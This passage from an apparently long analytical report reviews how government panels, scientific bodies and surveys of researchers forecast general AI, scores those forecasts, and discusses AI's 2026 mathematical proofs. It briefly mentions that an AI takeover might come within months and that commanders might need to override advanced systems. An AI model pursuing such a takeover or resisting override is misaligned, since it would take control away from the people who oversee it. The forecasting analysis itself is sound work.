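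The panel underestimated how general AI would become and overestimated how soon a narrow application, driving, would be ready, so it doesn't seem to have been uniformly biased against AI. In both cases it relied on what systems could already do. It took impressive prototypes as a sign that driving was nearly solved, and the lack of general systems as a sign that none was coming.

The panel's advice on spending has held up better than its view of AGI. It wanted the department to employ people who understood the fastest-moving areas of AI, fund basic research in those areas, including deep learning, and give researchers shared data and processors. General abilities later emerged from this kind of work. A department that followed the advice would have been better placed to notice them than one that had spent the money on the AGI research of 2016.

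### The call for a crash programme

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 of its members approved the report. They wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project would have national priority.

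The commission gave no date for AGI and no probability that the programme would succeed. Its definition would also have made success hard to recognise, because it described AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that exactly matched the best humans would meet only the first criterion.

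Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report of nearly 800 pages offered no evidence of this and mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China's published plan from 2017 did aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can pursue that without trying to build AGI. Helberg may still have been right, since a secret programme would leave little public evidence, but a reader of the report could not tell whether he was. Two other commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, when politicians of both parties were eager to outcompete China.

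The commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 expert witnesses, more than three times as many speakers as JASON heard, but the hearings covered every subject from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods. It did not explain how it had concluded that AGI was close enough to be worth racing for. JASON was wrong about deep learning, but it spent most of its report explaining how the technology worked, so later readers can find the mistake.

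### Whether the new confidence rests on better methods

Military writers also changed their tone. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, says that until recently strategists could laugh while "AI futurists were escorted out of the room". It suggests that the next five years may determine whether humanity survives, prospers or destroys itself. This gives policymakers a deadline, but the prediction is hard to get wrong because it allows for three very different outcomes.

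Some of the alarm came from outside the defence world. Perry World House's sceptical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* points to *AI 2027* and to a popular essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that AGI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. It calls the security concerns in *AI 2027* speculative and says that many defence intellectuals share them. If they do, agreement between defence experts and AI forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the defence experts may have borrowed their views from the forecasters.

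Forecasts can also lose their meaning when others repeat them. Gettel (2026), in *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, told readers of a defence journal that many experts predict artificial intelligence will "arrive by the end of this decade". He presumably meant AGI, since AI already existed and he went on to promise an estimate of when "the AGI threshold" would be crossed. JASON's distinction between AI and AGI would have made the claim clearer.

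In November 2026, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), published on the defence news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, because AI was speeding up AI research and could create "a runaway loop". A day earlier, Mowshowitz had described a similar shift in expectations in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also noted that many sceptics remained.

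Many of these people were responding to a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This is much better evidence than anything JASON had. The panel could describe recent successes, but it could not measure how fast general ability was growing, and AI systems at the time had no general ability to measure.

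Superintelligence in 2027 would require much more than that estimate shows. The acceleration would have to continue and extend from well-specified tasks to work where success is hard to define, such as choosing which research to pursue. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A claim that something "may" arrive "as soon as next year" will not be wrong if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027.

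The methods in defence documents have hardly changed, although the evidence available to defence readers has improved a great deal. In both 2017 and 2024, an advisory body listened to experts and stated a conclusion without giving a probability. Sarma and colleagues call the whole field's forecasting infrastructure "immature".

### Planning for something that may not happen

Military planners have good reason to prepare before they have an accurate forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 requires thorough planning even if it is unlikely. Planners choose plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and would need preparation, and they can argue about the probabilities while they prepare.

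Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2017 AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and that an unprepared country would lose $1 trillion if it did. The expected loss is $50 billion. An office that tracked progress and drew up plans might cost $10 million a year, or $200 million over the 20 years, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 0.4 percent. Even someone who was 95 percent sure that AGI would not arrive by 2037 should have wanted that office.

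JASON, by contrast, argued that slow progress towards AGI justified a small budget. It did not ask what the department would do if progress sped up, partly because officials had asked about unclassified basic research and not about contingency plans. The panel recommended that a group of experts track AI but, like the White House, it named no result that should make them reconsider AGI.

The 2024 commission took AGI seriously but planned for only one future, in which AGI is achievable, China is racing for it, and the United States is better off getting there first. Its recommendation did not cover what to do if AGI took 30 years, if an American push for AGI set off a Chinese one, or if nobody could control the result.

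Congress's response was closer to ordinary defence planning. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. A version became law that December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, with the committee given the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

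The committee must analyse "across multiple time horizons" the technologies that could lead to AGI, including language models, AI agents and chips modelled on the brain. It must also assess whether rivals are pursuing AGI, work out how to defend against its use, and consider how commanders could override advanced systems. Congress did not define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM to explain the provision. Without an agreed definition, members can disagree about how close AGI is even when they look at the same evidence, and the law did not require them to give probabilities.

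Sarma and colleagues recommend setting specific triggers that would force planners to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off. One example is an AI system that completes weeks-long software projects by itself. Another is AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Such triggers would have been useful in 2017, because even people who think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon can use them.

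Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. JASON had singled out this kind of oversight as the weak point of deep learning.

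The timetable is slow too. The deputy secretary must report the steering committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and the committee's authority expires at the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. If the experts in Defense One are right about 2027, the Pentagon's first public assessment of AGI could appear in the same year that superintelligence arrives.

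## Statements by scientific bodies and leading academics

In their reports, the White House and JASON both justified their doubts about general AI partly by citing what scientists believed. But the scientists' own organisations had said less about timing than those reports implied. Two panels of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and two convened by Stanford University reported between 2009 and 2025, and none gave a date for general AI. Individual academics made bolder claims, especially about what AI could do in mathematics, and events have since tested some of their doubts.

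### Four panels without a date

In 2008 the president of AAAI asked a group of leading researchers to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of human-level abilities. AAAI lists 25 members, including Margaret Boden, who later called AGI a pipe dream. The group met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim summary that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers.

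The summary contained no poll question, vote count or date. One of the panel's three focus groups had "timing" in its title, but the chairs instead described a group on shorter-term problems such as privacy and malicious software. The panel also did not say that general AI was far off, and a person can expect human-level machines within thirty years while doubting that they will set off an intelligence explosion.

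The panel made one confident claim when it suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and about scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable. The chairs gave no probability or time period for "low", so nobody can score the claim. They contrasted AI with genetic engineering in 1975, when biologists had to respond urgently to rapid developments, and wrote that AI researchers found their own field's pace somewhat disappointing. That view of the field's pace was a poor guide to the following 17 years. No intelligence explosion has happened, but the scientists' comfort is hard to share now that the AI Security Institute thinks self-improving systems have come a lot closer.

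The group on shorter-term problems did better. It warned that future malware might learn about its victims and act on what it learned, and it wanted research on defences before any such attack had occurred. Burnham described this kind of threat to MPs in 2026.

Eric Horvitz, one of the two chairs, later founded Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a new panel every few years. The first panel, 17 people led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published its report in September 2016. It was asked to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, not to predict when general AI would arrive. It still wrote that AI was no imminent threat to humankind, and that machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. That prediction concerns only JASON's second meaning of AGI, the ability to set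 independent goals.

The second Stanford panel, under Michael Littman of Brown University, reported in 2021. This time the organisers did ask about the prospects for more general AI, and the panel answered without giving a date. It classed the leading applications as narrow, but identified self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, as a route to more general systems. GPT-3 and its successors used that method. The panel had the advantage of writing a year after GPT-3 came out, but it did point readers to the right research.

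### What the 76 percent were asked

AAAI's next presidential panel had 24 members besides the society's president, seven of whom had also served on the 2008–09 panel. Their report, AAAI (2025), takes a different tone. According to its chapter on ethics and safety, the field had learned to avoid talking about the future after over-promising led to several "winters", but recent advances mean that some futuristic lines of thought are no longer futuristic.

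The panel also surveyed the society's community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research; roughly a fifth were students. Seventy-six percent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In a separate question, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

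Brookings described the first result as the view of 76 percent of the 475 researchers, but probably not all of them answered the question. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent chose reasoning, 36 percent chose the topic of the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the result represents 76 percent of a group of about 150 to 260 people.

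The survey result is a judgement about a method, so it also leaves the date open. Yet Fortune (2025) set the survey against predictions about timing, such as the remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AGI "could come as early as 2026". It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. LeCun's claim was also about method, so he and Amodei could both have been right.

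The clearest evidence against the view of the 76 percent would be a general AI that was simply a larger version of the systems of early 2025. Their view would also look steadily worse if larger models of the same kind overcame, one after another, the weaknesses that Brookings lists from the AAAI report: long-term planning, generalising beyond the training data, continual learning, memory, and reasoning about causes. It would look better if those weaknesses remained while developers spent ten times as much on training.

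Some of the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on an interface that kept the model's reasoning between steps. The sceptics were right that memory was a real obstacle, and the interface removed it, not a larger model. But the fix took only modest engineering, which shows that sceptics can be right that scale alone is not enough and still be badly wrong about how long the missing part will take.

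Of those who answered a related survey question about reasoning, 62 percent thought that symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in any system that reasoned as well as a person. The mathematical results of 2026 came from language models working with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean is symbolic, so these respondents could claim to have been partly right. But the models did much of the inventing, and "half of the techniques" is too vague to settle whether the claim was correct.

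### Two remarks about mathematics

Mathematics is a clearer test because other people set the problems long ago and a proof is either valid or not. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

In February 2025 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Skuse, in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that after AI did well at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, anyone who read only the hype would expect it to be getting PhDs in 2025 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Buzzard made no prediction of his own, though people have since repeated the line as a failed prediction. He called himself "slightly sceptical about whether the entire thing is going to work beyond some point". He said he had seen no evidence of AI doing research-level mathematics by itself,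 which was a fair report at the time.

The timetable he mocked was nearly exact. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* suggests that AI finished graduate school in February 2026, when models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. That was a few weeks behind the timetable, while the Riemann hypothesis was resolved on schedule.

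In a May 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Buzzard gave two reasons for doubt: mathematics is hard, and AI systems were poor at rigorous reasoning. He based the first on decades of experience but said he might be underestimating AI. After a later result, in July 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great time to be alive".

In MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (4 June 2025), Martin Bridson of Oxford, the Clay Institute's president, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the Millennium problems. The olympiad results did not astonish him. Coaches run training camps that teach teenagers to solve olympiad problems, and he saw no reason why people could not train a machine to do it too, but there is no such training for unsolved problems.

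Most readers would take Bridson's "very far away" to mean many years, and AI solved one of the problems 15 months later. In his defence, "far" could describe the ability of the systems of June 2025, which was limited. The models named in the same article scored 19 and 13 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems written for testing AI. Bridson's words carried weight because he headed the body that awards the prizes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on an expert forecasting panel, notes that one panellist cited his statement as grounds for a low estimate.

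| Date | Remark or result |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Buzzard describes the hype about a Riemann proof in 2026 |
| 4 June 2025 | Bridson says AI is very far from the Millennium problems |
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of the six olympiad problems |
| February 2026 | Models solve over half of the First Proof questions |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry |
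| July 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces an AI solution of the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI announces its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |

### The two proofs

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving results that no real fluid could produce. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reports that experts once called the problem centuries beyond their grasp. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI assigned the problem to about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model, and within 88 hours they proved that the equations can blow up, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

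The proof relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but most experts leave it out, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* predicted that some of them would call this a loophole. About ten weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force.

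Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, came up with the idea of using the force before any model finished the proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been developing the idea with AI for about a year, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI turned to it after hearing of their work, which the company denies.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and if the hypothesis is true, the real count is always close to the estimate. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. On 21 November independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checking programs, and every step was valid.

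Proof-checking programs confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but experts still have to confirm that the statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the day after the announcement. Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

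### Which doubts failed

Many sceptics had stressed the gap between olympiad problems and research. Sergei Gukov of Caltech, who coaches olympiad teams, told MIT Technology Review that new contest problems can be solved with old tactics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Willison (2025), said in July 2025 that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. The sceptics were right that success at the olympiad did not by itself show that a model could do research, but they overestimated the gap, since models went from the olympiad to a Millennium problem in 14 months.

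*Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 blog post, accepted that AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture but described a "huge chasm" between problems of that kind and the Millennium problems, which AI crossed within months. The post also forecast that nobody, human or machine, would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, in the writer's lifetime. The new proofs don't refute that forecast, because they concern a different Millennium problem.

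Gukov also worried about the length of proofs. Contest solutions take perhaps 10 to 40 steps. He thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might need a million lines of computer proof, and that no AI could search every possible sequence of that length. The actual proof was 17 times as long. He was right about the number of sequences, but a system that has learned which steps are worth trying does not have to try them all. Gukov knew this, and his group had built a system that combined many small moves into a few large ones.

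The argument about new concepts is harder to judge. The mathematician Geordie Williamson distinguished playing Go at a superhuman level from inventing Go. Several members of the LEAP panel thought that a Millennium problem would require deep new ideas or an entirely new kind of AI, and the median expert gave AI only a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027. The argument failed as a reason to expect no solution soon, perhaps because AI can produce new concepts, or perhaps because these problems needed fewer of them than people thought.

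The Navier–Stokes story gives some support to the second explanation, since the key idea was human. Nobody can yet tell which explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, which passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until someone extracts the main ideas, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why, and they can't say how original the proof is.

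Buzzard's complaint about rigour no longer applies to mathematics, partly because Lean catches the mistakes. A weaker doubt, about how often AI succeeds, has held up better. In April 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA described AI's record to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". AI can produce a few spectacular proofs and still have a low success rate, which matters a great deal outside mathematics.

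### Whether mathematics shows general ability

The best argument against treating these proofs as evidence of general intelligence starts from the fact that a machine can check them, which helps first in training. Physics World explains that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and developers use its most correct answers to improve it. A person normally has to identify those answers, but in mathematics a proof checker can do it, so the model can practise on a huge scale without human marking.

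Checking also helps when the model tackles a new problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in a thousand succeeds and that attempts are independent. In 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99 percent, and the checker will find it. If the task has no checker, such as deciding whether a company should enter a new market, the system can still produce 10,000 answers, but nobody knows which to trust, and an answer picked at random is right one time in a thousand. Real attempts at a hard proof are not independent, so the gain is smaller than in this example, but repeated attempts still help more when the answers can be checked.

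This fits the gap between Astra's time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability. Failing half the time does little harm when a computer discards the failures, but a great deal when a failure is an unpaid rent bill, as at the AI-run shop in San Francisco. AI has arguably reached revolutionary discovery, the top tier in Chen and colleagues' scheme, but it still does badly at work an ordinary shop manager handles.

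One weakness in Buckmaster's comparison of the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people use for many other kinds of work. In 2025 Litt listed what he saw as the obstacles to AI doing good mathematical research by itself: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If so, overcoming them in mathematics should also be some progress toward AI doing those jobs.

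A proof of 17 million lines is strong evidence of progress on long context and planning. But Lean supplies a clear reward, and every proof it accepts can serve as new training data, so mathematics can get around two of Litt's obstacles in a way that most jobs cannot. Lean also enforces consistency by rejecting proofs that contradict themselves.

People also chose the problems. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, acknowledged that the models lacked an understanding of purpose and had no broader agendas. Choosing which question deserves a year of effort is a large part of research, and of many other jobs, and proof checkers cannot evaluate that choice.

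The proofs should therefore change expectations most for work that a machine can test quickly, such as much of programming. Progress on such work could still affect when general AI arrives, because parts of AI research can also be tested quickly. A researcher can often find out within hours whether a change improved a small model. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic likewise covered well-specified tasks. If enough AI research can be checked this way, systems that are good mainly at checkable work could help build systems that are good at other work.

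## Surveys of AI researchers

Scientific societies have avoided giving dates for general AI, but individual researchers usually give one when surveyed. Their answers are easier to check than most institutional statements, because respondents attach probabilities to their dates and AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions several times. In 2016, researchers forecast the next five or six years fairly well. But the dates researchers give for general AI have depended heavily on the wording of the question and the year of the survey.

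### From conference polls to mass surveys

Early surveys were small and often polled attendees of conferences on general AI. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed one such conference in 2009 and published the results in 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 21 people answered, not anonymously, and that the response rate is unknown. The dates given for a 50 percent chance were 2030 for a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test, in which it has to be mistaken for a human in conversation, and 2045 for Nobel-level research. The 2030 date now looks late, since GPT-4 could surely have passed such an exam in 2023.

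At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said in more than 50 years, and 41 percent said never. These answers were very different from those in Baum's survey, but the question set a higher bar and the respondents were less committed to building general AI.

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. Half of those who gave a date expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, in the survey's looser sense, by 2040. The White House cited this result in 2016, but it depended heavily on people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median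 was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 percent. Neural networks got 40 percent, faster hardware 37 percent and large datasets 36 percent. The language models of the 2020s came from these last three, each of which most respondents had not chosen. HLMI may still need something else, but the experts did not foresee where the next decade's progress would come from.

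AI Impacts surveyed published authors instead of conference attendees. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it expanded this to six venues and offered each person $50. Grace and colleagues explain that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

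| Survey | People invited | Replies (response rate) | Event | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | AGI conference participants | 21 (unknown) | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Conference participants | 35 (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2040 |
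| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 259 on HLMI, 97 on FAOL (somewhat above 15%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half the authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to put general AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. These surveys do not fit that pattern, since the predicted wait ranged from 24 years in 2023 to 45 years in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala have studied older predictions.

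Researchers surveyed in 2016 were less sure than the White House was that year that human-level AI was more than 20 years away. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. Linear interpolation gives about 22 percent by 2036, the end of the period in which Holdren and Smith called broadly human-level machines "very unlikely", even though HLMI is the stricter standard. The paper came out in 2017, too late for officials to use, but a survey of the field would have given them a less confident answer than their unnamed private-sector experts did.

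AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and promised in its October 2025 *FAQ* to release the results soon, but it had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The newest published forecasts in the series therefore come from October 2023, before AI's big results in mathematics. Other sources have more recent expert forecasts. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about AGI in the round described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

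### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The equivalent date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved by one year.

Researchers changed their minds between the two surveys, and the obvious reason is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time. The larger pool of 2023 does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the newcomers' date. Chance does not explain it either. Among respondents asked to name a year, Grace and colleagues estimate a drop of 12.5 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

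If a year of news could move the date by 13 years, then 2060 was never firm enough to plan around, even if the news was surprising enough to justify the revision. An official who read the 2022 survey and allowed for an error of ten years either way would have found the next survey's date outside that range.

Some of the evidence behind the revision was also old, since GPT-3 had come out two years before the 2022 survey, when the forecast was still 2060. GPT-4 was a real advance and probably justified part of the revision. As for the rest, either respondents in 2022 had been slow to take GPT-3 into account, or those in 2023 overreacted to a popular product. The mathematical results of 2026 make the first explanation look better.

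Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do everything moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Sarma and colleagues take the direction of the change seriously because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way. But they warn that precise dates remain highly sensitive to definitions and method, as the surveys' own experiments with wording show.

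### How the wording changes the date

HLMI and FAOL should arrive close together, yet respondents put FAOL 69 years later in 2023 and 104 years later in 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the FAOL date is 69 years later than the HLMI date. One plausible cause is that, before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people who consider "every task" in the abstract. The HLMI question also told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which might make its date a little earlier, but hardly by 69 years.

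Papers that quote a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 papers that cited the survey. Seven reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL); six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. When he pooled the two questions and took the median curve instead of the average, the 50 percent date was 2073. This is no more correct than the survey's 2047 date for HLMI, but it comes from the same respondents.

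The other framing effect depends on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. It asked the other half how likely the event was by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. Because the split was random, the two halves should have had nearly the same beliefs.

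In 2016 the people who named a year put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 40 years away. Those asked about 40 years ahead should therefore have said about 50 percent, but their median answer was 30 percent. The same thing happened in 2023:

| Event | Median answer when asked for a year | Median answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 50% chance in 40 years | 30% chance within 40 years |
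| HLMI, 2023 | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| FAOL, 2023 | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

AI Impacts fitted curves to the 2023 responses and averaged them. The averaged forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 17 years for respondents who named years, and in 34 years for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts. It would have been about 2040 if the survey had asked everyone for a year, and about 2057 if it had asked everyone for a probability.

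The average of many guesses can be more accurate than most of them because errors that differ from person to person cancel out. But if a question leads everyone to give a later date, that error stays in the average, even if 2,000 people answer instead of 200.

Framing effects do not explain why the forecasts became shorter between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. The longer of the two 2023 answers was 34 years, still less than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. These surveys are therefore better evidence of how researchers' opinions have changed than of when general AI will arrive.

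The respondents also disagreed widely with one another. When Adamczewski pooled HLMI and FAOL, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. An institution that cites "the experts" for a date in the 2040s is citing the middle of a very wide range of forecasts.

### Scoring 32 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

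The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed another year for the work, counting a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly done it by February 2023. He judged that ten of the 32 tasks passed. The median respondent's implied probabilities for the tasks add up to about nine, so researchers had the overall pace roughly right.

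The researchers surveyed in 2016 had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Levermore then tested more sceptical and more bullish versions of their forecasts by multiplying or dividing every waiting time by 1.5. Either change made the score worse, at 0.26 or 0.27. On this evidence, researchers in 2016 were not biased in either direction about the next few years.

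The score is sensitive to individual judgements, though. Two days after publishing, Levermore reversed two of them, deciding that AI could not yet beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II under the survey's conditions, and that it could explain its moves in games. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21. The whole rise came from the second change. He had treated the forecast for explaining moves as 10 percent, so the penalty for that task went from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 tasks. Two more changes like it would have raised the score to 0.26.

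His rounding rule also makes the researchers look more sceptical than they were. Respondents had given three estimates for each task, and he rounded down to the nearest one. For writing simple Python code, they gave a 10 percent chance after three years and 50 percent after ten. Their probability at five and a half years was somewhere in between, about 24 percent if it rose in a straight line, but he scored it as 10 percent. Across all the tasks, the rounded probabilities add up to about seven expected successes instead of nine.

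Levermore thought this rule was unfair to the researchers, and it was for tasks that AI achieved. The penalty for the Python task was 0.81, when straight-line interpolation would have given 0.57. But the rule favored the researchers on tasks that AI did not achieve. They had implied a chance of about 43 percent that AI would handle telephone banking as well as human staff, and he scored this miss as if they had said 10 percent. Redoing his corrected scoring with straight-line interpolation for all 32 tasks gives about 0.22, so the two effects nearly cancel.

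A tougher benchmark is a forecaster who knows nothing about individual tasks and gives each one the respondents' average probability, about 29 percent. That forecaster would also have scored about 0.22. The researchers therefore deserve credit for judging the general pace, but their views about which tasks would come sooner did almost nothing to improve their overall score.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected at text generation and coding, but slower at game-playing and robotics. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts were right overall. Some of the slower tasks may not have been hard. Respondents gave AI a 90 percent chance of beating the best players at *Angry Birds* within six years, and this probably counts as a miss because no major laboratory tried.

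### The same milestones ten years on

In 2016, the survey's respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 28 of the 32 tasks by 2026. Two of the other four tasks were in mathematics.

| Task in the 2016 survey | 50 percent date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not done by February 2023, by Levermore's judgement |
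| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Done in early 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | Done by February 2023, by Levermore's judgement |
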